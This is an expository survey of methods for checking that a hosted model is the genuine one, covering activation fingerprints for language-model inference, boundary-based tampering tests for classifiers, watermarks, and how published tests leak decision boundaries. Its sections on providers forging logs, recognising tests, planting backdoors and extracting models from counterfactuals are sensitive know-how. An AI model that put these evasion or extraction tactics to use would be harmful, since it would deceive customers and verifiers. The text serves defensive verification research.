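Computers round after each operation, so the order can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Processors differ in how they group such sums, and a network performs millions of them.

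In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) showed that this can change a label. They searched for images that one family of processors would classify differently from three others, although every machine ran the same network and software. The search succeeded for 70.5% of the 400 clothing photographs it started from, and for 28.25% of 400 images of animals and vehicles. Five generations of processor labelled one clothing image a "shirt", with a score between 50.00004% and 50.00011%, while two older ones labelled it a "coat", with 49.99996%. Each machine gave the same answer every time, so an owner who tested on only one would not have found the difference.

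This disproves the guarantee, but it does not show that false alarms are common. Schlögl and colleagues searched for inputs whose top two scores differed by less than about one part in a million. Sensitive inputs are moved towards the boundary, but not with the goal of getting that close. The search found no such images for ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, in a reasonable time, and it tested only ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

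An owner can reduce the risk by running the candidate inputs on several kinds of machine and discarding any whose top two scores are nearly equal, though this makes the test slightly less sensitive. A verifier comparing scores should allow a small numerical difference rather than require identical digits, even after rounding, since 0.49499 rounds to 0.49 but 0.49501 rounds to 0.50.

Language models on graphics processors vary much more. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same prompt to one large model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers vary because the order of the additions depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, but a check that has to work across providers needs a tolerance.

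### Intermediate values and a trusted auditor

The outputs of a network's inner layers contain more information than its final answer, but a provider may be unwilling to show them to customers because they reveal something about the model. In *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore give these outputs to an auditor whom both sides trust.

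Their check uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before the service opens, the auditor benchmarks the model at several stages of its training and records its accuracy and the mutual information between its inputs and each layer's output. A regression then links the two. Once the service is running, a client can send the auditor compressed inputs and the answers it received. The auditor estimates the model's accuracy from the layer outputs, without knowing the correct answers. The auditor also measures the mutual information between consecutive layers, and between the layers and the final answer, to find out whether the provider has faked the layer outputs.

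A check based on mutual information addresses whether the model is any good, which sensitive inputs do not. It is probably a weaker test of whether two models are the same. Mutual information describes a whole set of inputs, so one altered answer in a large batch may barely affect it. It also stays the same if a layer re-encodes its output reversibly, so two models with different weights can produce the same value. The client and the provider must both trust the auditor, who sees compressed inputs and internal values that neither side would publish.

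### Logging the activations of a language model

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Several recent checks require the provider to record a short fingerprint of these vectors. A verifier with the reference weights later runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model, computes a fingerprint in the same way and compares the two. Checking the answer is faster than writing it because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

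In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) record the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. When they recomputed the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, 99.5% of the exponents among the top 128 values matched exactly, compared with 91.5% across the whole vector. They pack the 128 values into the coefficients of a polynomial, so the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full vectors would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough.

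In their experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms across several types of graphics processor. Karvonen and colleagues disagree about precision, saying that a single fixed threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. When they trained a separate classifier for each model on the same recorded values, it detected 4-bit quantization after a few tokens, so the problem seems to be the threshold rather than the values.

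Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, is simpler. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, which turns the activation vector a into a few numbers, f = Pa. The verifier computes f itself and measures its distance from the provider's f. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the full vectors are far apart, the short ones usually are too. Two tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit model from the correct one almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, took 16 to 20 tokens to detect in the noisiest model. When the provider and the verifier also used different graphics processors, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, while the *TOPLOC* fingerprint needed 32.

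Developers have already used such a check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a language model partly on answers generated on contributors' computers, which the developers did not control. Validators checked *TOPLOC* fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributors could generate the answers. They could also check a random sample of batches instead of every batch, because contributors did not know which batches the validators would check and risked a penalty on any of them.

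### A correct log for text the model did not write

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an activation log shows only that the reference model produces these activations when it reads this text, not that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the advertised model once, and submit the log from that run, which would match the reference perfectly.

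This might still save the provider money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would bring back the cost the provider was trying to avoid. They report that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the real one, writing with it and then forging the log would cost 30% to 43% as much as honest service. A verifier can detect this forgery by also checking how the model chose its words, which is possible if both sides fix the random seed in advance. *INTELLECT-2* includes a separate check on word choice for its contributors.

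A provider could also serve customers with one model and answer the verifier with another. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, raises this objection to *SVIP* (2024). In that scheme, the provider returns processed activations, and the user feeds them to a small secret model trained to perform well only on activations from the right language model. Liu assumes that the user requests the activations after receiving the answer, which gives the provider time to compute them with the right model. In *SVIP*'s description, the provider returns them with the text, so the objection may not apply in full. Ong and colleagues also object that a provider could sign up as a customer and obtain the secret.

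Liu's solution is to make the provider commit to its values before the verifier chooses which ones to check. A published auxiliary network converts the activations for each token into a long list of features, most of them zero, and the provider keeps the 32 largest. The provider hashes these entries, then hashes the hashes together until a single value remains, and sends that value with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions for the provider to reveal. The provider cannot alter an entry without changing the final hash. The verifier compares the revealed features with reference values for 96 published prompts and does not have to run the model.

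All 17 substitutes that Liu tried failed the check, including some trained specifically to pass it, but Liu makes no claim about a fully retrained substitute. The largest model had 9 billion weights. Committing added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one. The commitment doesn't prove that the provider computed the features from the text it served. Liu estimates that running the real model alongside a substitute costs 97% as much as honest service, which would leave little reason to cheat, but the estimate rests on a measurement from one system.

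### What the provider has to disclose

The checks differ in what they require the provider to hand over and in who needs the weights.

| Check | What the provider hands over | Who needs the reference weights |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | labels or scores for a few inputs | the owner, to build the test |
| Zhu and colleagues | layer outputs, to the auditor | the provider only |
| Ong and colleagues | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | the verifier, for every check |
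| Karvonen and colleagues | a few numbers per logged token | the verifier, for every check |
| *SVIP* | processed activations, to the user | whoever trains the secret model |
| Liu | a hash, then 32 features per revealed position | whoever records the reference values |

A verifier who has the weights learns nothing new about the model from a TOPLOC or DiFR fingerprint, because anyone with the weights and the text can compute it. But the customer loses some privacy, because the verifier needs the prompt and the answer to repeat the calculation. This matters little if customers check their own conversations, but a hospital might not want to send patient records to an outside verifier.

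If the provider keeps its weights secret, an outsider cannot repeat the calculation, and handing over raw activations would reveal something about the model. Some 2026 schemes therefore combine a commitment with a cryptographic proof. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to the model and sends each customer a commitment to the scores behind every word choice, which takes about 1 kilobyte of storage per token. Some customers are auditors, who identify themselves only after receiving an answer and then demand a proof. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between sections of the calculation, then proves that it computed randomly chosen sections correctly. The method works on models with 70 billion weights, but loading and committing to one took about 387 gigabytes of memory. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also aims to let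 a customer check an answer without rerunning the model or seeing its internal values.

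## Can class labels alone reveal a changed model?

Many classification services return only the top label, so a verifier has to look for changes close to the decision boundary.

In the lender's network, lowering the income weight from 2 to 1.8 moves the boundary from debt at twice income to debt at 1.8 times income. Only applicants between the two boundaries get a different answer. If incomes and debts were spread evenly between 0 and 10, that would be about 2.8% of applicants. Lowering the weight to 1.98 instead would affect only 0.25%. But the original network narrowly approves an applicant whose debt is 1.99 times her income, and it would refuse her after either change.

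Her label would not reveal a change in the other direction, because raising the income weight moves the boundary away from her. To detect that, the verifier needs an applicant on the "refuse" side, with a debt of perhaps 2.01 times income. No applicant's label can reveal a change that leaves the boundary where it was. For example, doubling both weights changes every score off the boundary but no labels, so only a verifier who sees scores would notice.

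### How many queries a check needs

Suppose that each test input changes label with probability p when the model has changed, and that the tests are independent. Then all n tests miss the change with probability (1 − p)^n. To bring the missing rate down to 1%, the verifier needs

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance that one test changes label | Queries for a 1% missing rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
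| 5% | 90 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 2 |

Raising p from 5% to 50% reduces the number of queries needed from 90 to 7, but raising it further to 90% only reduces it from 7 to 2. Partial substitution is much harder to catch. If a provider sends only a tenth of its requests to the changed model, a test that would otherwise detect the change half the time detects it 5% of the time, so the verifier needs 90 queries instead of 7.

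The independence assumption is reasonable if the verifier draws tests at random from a large pool and faces one changed model. It fails when p is averaged over different kinds of change. If half of all attacks flipped the label on every test and the other half flipped none, the average p would be 50%, but seven tests would miss half the attacks. The formula therefore applies only to a change whose p is known.

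### Inputs on which all classes tie

*AID* (2021) introduced test inputs called *edge-points*. It reports that checking only the top label on at most four of them detected eight kinds of change, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with no false alarms. The claim of no false alarms, like the similar claim for sensitive samples, assumes that the host's processor rounds numbers the same way as the owner's.

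*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes AID as a search for an input whose *logits* are as equal as possible. Logits are the raw numbers that a classifier's last step turns into class scores. If they are nearly equal, the input lies near the boundary between all the classes at once. The search uses gradients to adjust the input, so building the test requires the model's weights. Running the finished test requires only class labels.

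Edge-points did less well in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which tested them against a lightly trained backdoor. A single edge-point changed label 62% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in 10 classes. The rate was 48% for a network that recognises 43 traffic signs and 29% for one that recognises 102 kinds of flower. By the formula, four edge-points would detect the backdoor 98%, 93% and 75% of the time. The formula seems to fit here, since randomly matched pairs of edge-points detected the backdoor 85%, 75% and 48% of the time, against predictions of 85%, 73% and 50%. The paper tested edge-points as a rival to its own method, and their inventors might have tuned them better.

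Performance may decline with the number of classes because it is hard to make 102 logits equal at once. After 1,000 steps of a similar search, Gao, Tang and colleagues found that the spread of the logits relative to their average was 0.07 for the 10-class network, 4.46 for the 43-class network and 41.95 for the 102-class network. The inputs for the 102-class network were therefore far from giving all classes equal logits.

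### Finding the boundary without the weights

PublicCheck, the method of Wang and colleagues, finds the boundary by querying the reference model. It uses an *autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter set of numbers, its *latent code*, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Changing the code slightly alters features such as texture or colour rather than scattered pixels. The builder makes a test input as follows:

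1. Encode an ordinary reference image.
2. Search for the smallest change to the code that makes the reference model give the rebuilt image a different label.
3. Add random noise centred on that change and decode the result, which gives images slightly to either side of the boundary.
4. Discard images that look unnatural, and record the reference model's label for one of the rest.

Wang and colleagues call these images "encysted samples" because they surround the boundary. In step 2, the builder cannot follow gradients, so the search tries random variations of the code and moves towards those that narrow the gap between the top two scores, usually for fewer than 100 rounds. This search needs scores from the reference model, although Wang and colleagues also mention a greedy search that could probably work from labels. They trained the autoencoder on a fifth of the available data in the main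 experiments, and a twentieth worked almost as well.

The width of the noise in step 3 determines how close the tests lie to the boundary. Narrower noise gives more sensitive tests but takes longer. On a graphics card, the narrowest setting takes about 7.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.6 seconds for the widest. The next table compares the measured detection rates for two widths with those the formula predicts from the one-test rate.

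| Noise width | | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | measured | 30.3% | 53.4% | 66.4% | 84.3% |
| | formula | | 51.4% | 66.1% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | measured | 59.0% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| | formula | | 83.2% | 93.1% | 98.8% |

The formula fits well when the noise is wide, but when it is narrow, two tests do much better than predicted. They also do better than two tests drawn at random from one large pool could do on average, so they must complement each other. Taking each test from a different reference image may help by spreading the tests along the boundary.

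At the default width of 0.05, five tests detected every backdoor and every pruned model that Wang and colleagues tried, on four sets of images. Randomly chosen images detected the backdoors only 10–20% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report that two of their tests detected a pruned CIFAR-10 classifier 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. But the original experiment by He and colleagues also had a detection rate of 84.4% with two inputs (it missed 15.56% of cases), so the two rates being compared may come from different compressed networks.

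These experiments used three ways of planting a backdoor, plus pruning. Bai, He and colleagues later tried subtler changes, including attacks meant to alter the model's answer to a single image. Five PublicCheck tests sometimes missed these changes.

### Where several classes meet

Bai, He and colleagues place their tests where a chosen number of classes, K, have equal scores. PublicCheck usually works near a boundary between two classes, and AID aims for a tie between all of them. The new method, IBSF, can do either or anything in between. The builder starts from an ordinary image, takes the K classes with the highest scores, and adjusts the pixels to maximise

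−Σ y_i log y_i,

where y_i is the score of class i and the sum covers only those K classes. A limit on the total adjustment keeps the image looking like the original.

They also try to prove that a larger K makes a test more sensitive. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy −Σ y'_i log y_i, where y_i is the score before tampering and y'_i is the score after. If tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, the average new score equals the old one, and the expected sensitivity becomes −Σ y_i log y_i. When K classes tie at 1/K each, this equals log K, which grows with K.

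The proof is weaker than it looks, because it measures sensitivity by cross-entropy, which is not zero when nothing has changed. At a K-way tie, an untouched model already has a sensitivity of log K. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. At an exact tie between K classes, a small random disturbance decides which class wins. If each is equally likely to win, the label still matches the recorded one with probability 1/K, so the test detects the change with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real tests are close to a tie, not exactly at one, and real tampering favours some classes over others.

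The experiments support the direction of the argument. Bai, He and colleagues made ten altered models for each of six kinds of change and ran 100 random tests on each model. For attacks aimed at individual images on CIFAR-10, a single test input detected the change 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10, more than double PublicCheck's rate. With a large enough K, five tests detected all six kinds of change every time, on three datasets. This result is believable because the formula predicts 99.5% detection for five tests that each work 65.2% of the time.

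Trojan attacks were the exception at K = 2. One IBSF test did slightly worse than one sensitive sample, because these attacks change the last layer heavily and sensitive samples target that layer. At K = 10, IBSF did better on trojan attacks too.

Tests with a large K are less varied. Ten classes form 45 pairs (K = 2) but only one group of ten (K = 10), so tests with a smaller K can cover more of the boundary. This variety matters if some tests leak. When Bai, He and colleagues simulated a leak of 1,000 tests, the detection rate of new tests made from other images fell by only about 10%.

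Building an IBSF test requires the model's weights, but anyone who can get the model's class labels can run it. Each test took 0.17 seconds to build for a small network and 8.41 seconds for an image model with 306 million weights. PublicCheck can build tests without the weights, but Bai, He and colleagues see little practical value in this because the owner has the weights and can build the tests or ask someone trusted to do so. They add that someone who builds tests only by querying a model cannot confirm that it is the genuine one. If the model had already been altered, the altered version would pass the tests.

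### Steep boundaries

Two inputs can be equally uncertain and still differ in their sensitivity to a change in the model, as with the two applicants who scored 0.525. The one with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.9 is refused if the income weight falls below 1.9, while the one with an income of 10 and a debt of 19.9 is refused if it falls below 1.99.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, look for places like the second applicant's, where the boundary is steep. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, describe the search as minimising

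variance(z) − λ‖z‖,

where z is the list of the K largest logits, ‖z‖ is its length as a vector and λ sets the balance. A small variance means that the K classes nearly tie. A large ‖z‖ is meant to make the scores react strongly to changes in the weights. SDBF also selects tests that cover different parts of the boundary. Bai, Li and colleagues report that it is both more sensitive and cheaper than earlier label-only methods. Like IBSF, it needs the weights to build a test and only labels to run it.

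Gao, Tang and colleagues combined the same two aims a year earlier. They postulate, without proof, that large logits usually come from large values inside the network, and that a change to a weight matters more when it multiplies a large value. They also record two versions of each test input, one just before it crosses the decision boundary and one just after, so that a shift of the boundary in either direction should change one of the labels. A single pair detected their backdoor 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, 92.6% on traffic signs and 99.2% on flowers.

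A verifier that sees only labels may not be able to achieve those rates. To avoid balancing 102 logits, the method adds a layer, generated from a secret key, that combines all the classes into two. The verifier adds the same layer when running the test, which seems to require the deployed model's detailed outputs. The pairs may also be too sensitive. On the flower network, they changed label 68% of the time after further training with a learning rate of 10^−10, although no ordinary test image changed label. Running an intact model on a different processor might also change the pairs' labels, which would raise a false alarm.

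### Training tests against altered copies

All these searches target the boundary. The owner can instead make altered copies of the model and search directly for inputs that expose them. MiSentry, as Hoque and colleagues describe it, adjusts an input so that the reference model's prediction differs as much as possible from the altered copies' predictions. An input on which two similar models disagree will often be near the boundary, although MiSentry does not aim for it. The verifier needs only labels, but the owner needs the weights to make the copies.

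One variant of PublicCheck uses a similar idea. The test builder trains a stand-in for the reference model on similar data, makes an attacked version of it, and looks for images on which the two disagree. With a single test, this raised the detection rate for backdoors by 22 percentage points on handwritten digits and about 11 on CIFAR-10. The gain nearly disappeared with two or more tests. Because the builder chooses which attack to imitate, the resulting tests could be less useful against a new attack.

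The original papers used different networks and attacks, so their detection rates are hard to compare. Hoque and colleagues tested the methods on the same models. They combined three types of network with three sets of images and altered each of the nine reference models in 30 ways. The changes covered backdoors, targeted attacks, bit flips, quantization, pruning and retraining of the last layer. For each method, they compared how often the label changed on 500 of its test inputs and on 500 ordinary images. The table gives the difference in percentage points and the number of queries the formula would require if p equaled that difference.

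| Method | To build the test | To run it | Label changes above ordinary images | Queries for a 1% missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | weights | labels | 42.3 points | 9 |
| IBSF | weights | labels | 38.7 points | 10 |
| PublicCheck | queries and sample data | labels | 22.3 points | 19 |
| MiSentry | weights and altered copies | labels | 13.7 points | 32 |
| Sensitive samples | weights | labels | 5.9 points | 76 |

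The query numbers are rough. The true p is somewhat higher than the difference, because ordinary images sometimes change label too, so fewer queries would be needed. But some changes are much harder to detect than average and would need more. Either way, for most of these methods, five tests are probably too few for a verifier who does not know what kind of change to expect. Methods that look for ties between several classes rank higher, which fits the results in the IBSF paper. MiSentry's tests must also stay similar to ordinary inputs, which may explain part of its low score.

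### Watermarks that a query can read

No method in that table alters the reference model. An owner can also alter the model before release so that it gives chosen answers to certain queries, and later tampering changes those answers. This is a watermark in the proper sense. Gao, Tang and colleagues also call their pairs a watermark, although they do not change the model's weights.

*DeepAuth* (Lao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) plants such a mark by moving the boundary slightly. The owner alters an ordinary image step by step until its label changes, say from "cat" to "dog", then retrains the model to call the altered image "cat". The training set also includes the image from one step earlier, still labelled "cat", and the image from one step later, still labelled "dog". This moves the boundary from just before the altered image to just after it. Because the image is still close to the boundary,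 further changes to the model are likely to flip its planted label.

Retraining should not change the model's answers on ordinary inputs, so the owner chooses images that needed a large alteration before their label changed, since few real inputs resemble them. The owner also balances the classes, because retraining on too many images labelled "cat" would shift the boundary for ordinary cats.

Each licensee can receive a copy with different planted answers, so the owner can tell which copy is answering a query as well as whether it has changed. An unmodified model would not let the owner identify the copy. Lao and colleagues made 1,024 distinct copies for each of several settings, and planting the answers succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. A trusted server stores the images and expected labels for each copy.

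Marking changes the model slightly. On CIFAR-10, with the gentler training, it changed 2.08% of ordinary answers. Accuracy hardly changed, because about 0.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 0.79% from wrong to right. The backdoor that Gao, Tang and colleagues planted in their own CIFAR-10 network changed only 0.86% of ordinary answers. A customer who wants exactly the model that the owner evaluated might reasonably prefer a check that leaves it unchanged. Marking also has to happen before release, while an owner can make test inputs for a model that is already running.

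### Whom PublicCheck asks the user to trust

A customer has no reason to trust a check that the provider runs on itself. Wang and colleagues therefore designed PublicCheck for a provider that may change the model, profit from the change and lie about it. Besides the owner and the provider, their setting includes an agent who sells access to the model without seeing inside it, and the clients who pay for answers. Any of the four should be able to run the check. The design adds an independent verification server, and it works like this:

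1. The owner sends the server the reference model and an encrypted sample of data. The agent receives the key to the data.
2. The agent asks the server to decrypt the data and start PublicCheck. The server trains the autoencoder once and builds a large pool of test inputs with their recorded labels.
3. A user pays the server for a small set of tests, usually about seven, and sends them to the deployed model as normal queries.
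4. The user compares the labels. A single mismatch means that the deployed model differs from the reference.

Each user receives a set of tests to use once, within a limited time, because the provider sees every query it answers and could prepare for a repeated test. The server therefore needs a constant supply of new tests. This is the main reason Wang and colleagues care about how much work it takes to make them, and why they build them from random noise, which can provide as many as the server needs.

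It also partly answers the objection that the owner could build the tests from the weights, because an owner who does not want to keep producing tests can have the server produce them. PublicCheck needs only queries, so the owner could deliver the model as a sealed program, and the server would never have to read the weights. The owner could sign the program so that the server can confirm, before building any tests, that it has the owner's unaltered reference model.

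The design requires users to trust the server instead of the provider. A dishonest or careless server could record the wrong labels and make an honest provider look guilty. It could also supply images far from the boundary, which almost any altered model would pass, or give the tests to the provider in advance. The user cannot detect any of this without a reference model for comparison, which the user does not have. The server also holds a copy of the model and a sample of the owner's data, and every test it sells discloses something about where the boundary lies.

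Moving the trust can still be worthwhile. The provider saves money by serving a smaller model, whereas the operator of an independent server has no such motive unless somebody pays them. The owner can also audit the server by running some of its tests on the reference model and checking the recorded labels. Users then have to trust the owner to be honest, but they must do so anyway because the owner decides what the reference model is. Bai, He and colleagues also rely on a trusted third party to store and hand out tests. An owner who builds and runs the tests alone doesn't need a third party, but then nobody else can check the result.

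### Checking with ordinary inputs

The advantage of specially made tests also depends on the provider treating them like any other query. Hoque and colleagues found that providers could often recognise such tests, and that this cancelled the tests' query savings over ordinary inputs.

A verifier can still use ordinary inputs, but needs more queries. After the backdoor attack by Gao, Tang and colleagues, 0.86% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images changed label, as did 3.2% of the flower images. To reduce the chance of missing the change to 1%, the verifier would need 534 queries for the CIFAR-10 network and 142 for the flower network. None of the ordinary traffic-sign images changed label, so the formula can't give a number of queries for that network. Larger changes are much easier to find. Retraining the traffic-sign network with a learning rate of 0.001 changed 39% of ordinary labels, so 10 queries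 would be enough.

If 459 randomly chosen ordinary inputs all receive the recorded label, the verifier can be 99% confident that the deployed model differs from the reference on fewer than 1% of such inputs. This holds for any kind of change, including attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the sample resembles what users send and the provider serves the same model throughout. By contrast, seven matching answers near the boundary rule out only changes that would have been likely to change those seven labels.

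False alarms should also be rarer, because few ordinary inputs are close enough to the boundary for a rounding difference to change their label. A verifier who still worries about false alarms can tolerate one mismatch and keep the same 99% confidence by sending 662 inputs instead of 459.

The owner may not need to send extra queries if customers agree to share some of their inputs and the labels they received. The owner can then run those inputs through the reference model and compare the labels. These inputs come from real use, but a hospital may be unwilling to share its patients' images.

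Testing a model on ordinary inputs can't reveal a trojan that leaves the labels for all such inputs unchanged. Testing it on inputs near the decision boundary might reveal the trojan if planting it also shifted the boundary there.

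## How much do test inputs reveal about the decision boundary?

Paul and Zuzak object that AID's test inputs lie near the decision boundary and so "may leak key details of the model", but they do not measure the leak. They judge integrity checks by four criteria taken from AID, which are how often a check detects a change, how much it slows the device, how often its verdict is wrong, and how well it carries over to other models. Bai, He and colleagues simulated a leak of 1,000 tests, but they measured how well new tests still worked, not what the leaked tests revealed about the model. Direct measurements of what integrity tests reveal are hard to find, so the size of the leak has to be estimated from geometry and from research on copying models.

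### Inequalities and equations

A classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might have a straight decision boundary a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = b. To copy the classifier, a competitor needs a₁, a₂ and b. An ordinary labelled point gives only an inequality, because the label shows which side of the boundary the point is on but not how far away. If the classifier refuses (0, 0) and approves (4, 4), infinitely many lines could separate the two points.

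Each point exactly on the boundary gives an equation in a₁, a₂ and b. If the competitor knows that (0, 2) and (4, 0) are on the boundary, then 2a₂ = b and 4a₁ = b. Multiplying a₁, a₂ and b by the same nonzero factor doesn't move the line, so the competitor can set b = 4 and get a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. The boundary is x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, and the label of one point off the line shows which side is "approve".

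When a network takes d input numbers, fixing a flat boundary requires d boundary points in general position, meaning that no point's equation follows from the others. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a competitor would need 3,072 such points to fix one flat boundary.

Ordinary labels still reveal something about the decision boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out which further labels follow from a given set when the boundary is flat. Any point between two approved points must be approved. On a line from a refused point through an approved one, every point beyond the approved one must also be approved. The boundary could run anywhere in the gap between the regions settled in this way.

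Real test inputs are near the boundary rather than exactly on it, so their equations are approximate. The effect on the estimated slope depends on how far apart the inputs are. Suppose the competitor knows the height of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 to within 0.1 at two places. If these are at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 4, the competitor can estimate the slope of −0.5 to within 0.05. If they are at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.4, the slope could be anything from −1 to 0. A good set of tests is close to the boundary and well spread out along it, so it also helps a competitor estimate the boundary.

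When three or more classes tie exactly on a test input, the input lies on several boundaries at once, and a tie between K classes gives K − 1 independent equations. But in two dimensions, three classes usually meet at a single point, and knowing that point does not reveal the directions of the three boundaries. For the same reason, a collection of exact ten-way ties from one flat region would show where the boundaries meet but would not distinguish one boundary from another. Test inputs with a large K may therefore reveal less than their number of equations suggests, although real test inputs are only close to a tie.

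### The point where the search began

A competitor can work out the decision boundary from a single point on it if they also know where the search for that point started. Otto and colleagues prove this for a flat boundary when the point is the nearest one to the start in straight-line distance. The shortest line from the start to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the line gives the boundary's orientation and its endpoint gives the position.

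For example, the nearest point to (3, 3) on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 is (2, 1). Subtracting (2, 1) from (3, 3) gives (1, 2), so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. Substituting (2, 1) into a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = b then gives b = 4. The same calculation works with 3,072 inputs, so one such pair of points replaces 3,072 boundary points.

The result depends on how the search measures distance. If it minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it moves from (3, 3) to (3, 0.5), changing only the second input. The competitor learns that the second input has more weight than the first, but not how much more. In this case, Otto and colleagues' method normally needs d + 1 nearest points, or 3,073 for the image. Stopping a fixed distance beyond the boundary gives the model little protection. With straight-line distance, one such point and one ordinary label are enough, assuming the competitor knows the margin. With other distances,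 the number of queries doubles.

None of this applies directly to PublicCheck or IBSF, because neither produces the boundary point nearest to the original image. Still, an owner who publishes tests has no reason to publish the original images with them.

### Many flat pieces

The decision boundary of a deep network with ReLU neurons is made of flat pieces, as *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes. Within a region of inputs where the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function, so the boundary is flat. The boundary typically bends where it crosses into another region and a neuron switches on or off. A large network has a huge number of these regions.

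Other networks have curved boundaries. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) computed exact boundary points for a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes and used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Along straight lines between pairs of these points, the scores for the two classes moved well away from 0.5, whereas they would have stayed at 0.5 if the boundary were flat. A competitor who knows two boundary points therefore cannot assume that the straight line between them lies on the boundary.

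Ten disclosed tests thus reveal very little about the decision boundary of an image classifier. They provide about ten equations, while determining a single flat piece of the boundary takes 3,072. Even a public pool of several thousand tests would probably be spread over too many pieces to determine any of them exactly. But a large pool could help a competitor train a copy that is right most of the time, which may be enough for their purposes.

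Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, estimate how many points would be enough if each came with its starting point. They divide the input space into cells so small that the boundary is flat in each, which means that one nearest boundary point per cell is sufficient. Suppose the boundary passes through k cells, and a random starting point leads to any given one of them with probability at least v. After n random starting points, the chance of having covered every cell is at least

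1 − k(1 − v)^n.

With 100 cells and v = 1%, 757 points give at least a 95% chance of covering every cell. With 10,000 cells and v = 0.01%, the same chance requires about 122,000 points. Dissanayake and Dutta do not say how many cells a real network would have.

### Copies made from counterfactual explanations

The closest experimental evidence comes from *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant and says it would have approved her with slightly less debt, that hypothetical applicant is a point near the boundary. *DualCF* (2022) points out that the boundary must lie between the original input and its counterfactual, because the two have different labels. The test pairs from Gao, Tang and colleagues bracket the boundary in the same way, but more tightly.

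*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that a competitor can use counterfactual explanations to train a faithful copy of a model with few queries. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, reports a copy with about 93% fidelity on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related.

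That approach treats a counterfactual as an ordinary approved applicant, ignoring the fact that it lies near the boundary. Training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the labelled examples, so the copy's boundary ends up too far into the "refuse" side. Dissanayake and Dutta instead treat counterfactuals as borderline by penalising the copy during training for scoring one below 0.5, but not for scoring one above.

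The experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, trained on four datasets. Each copy used 400 queries. Every query returned a label, and queries about refused applicants also returned a counterfactual. The table gives average fidelity on held-out data.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals treated as ordinary points | Counterfactuals treated as borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 91% | 94% |
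| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit-card default) | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 91% | 96% |

On the credit-card data, the competitor's copy disagreed with the original network on 11% of applicants, but on only 1% when the competitor knew that the points were borderline. The competitor did not need to know the network's architecture either, since copies with an extra hidden layer reached 94% to 97% agreement with the original.

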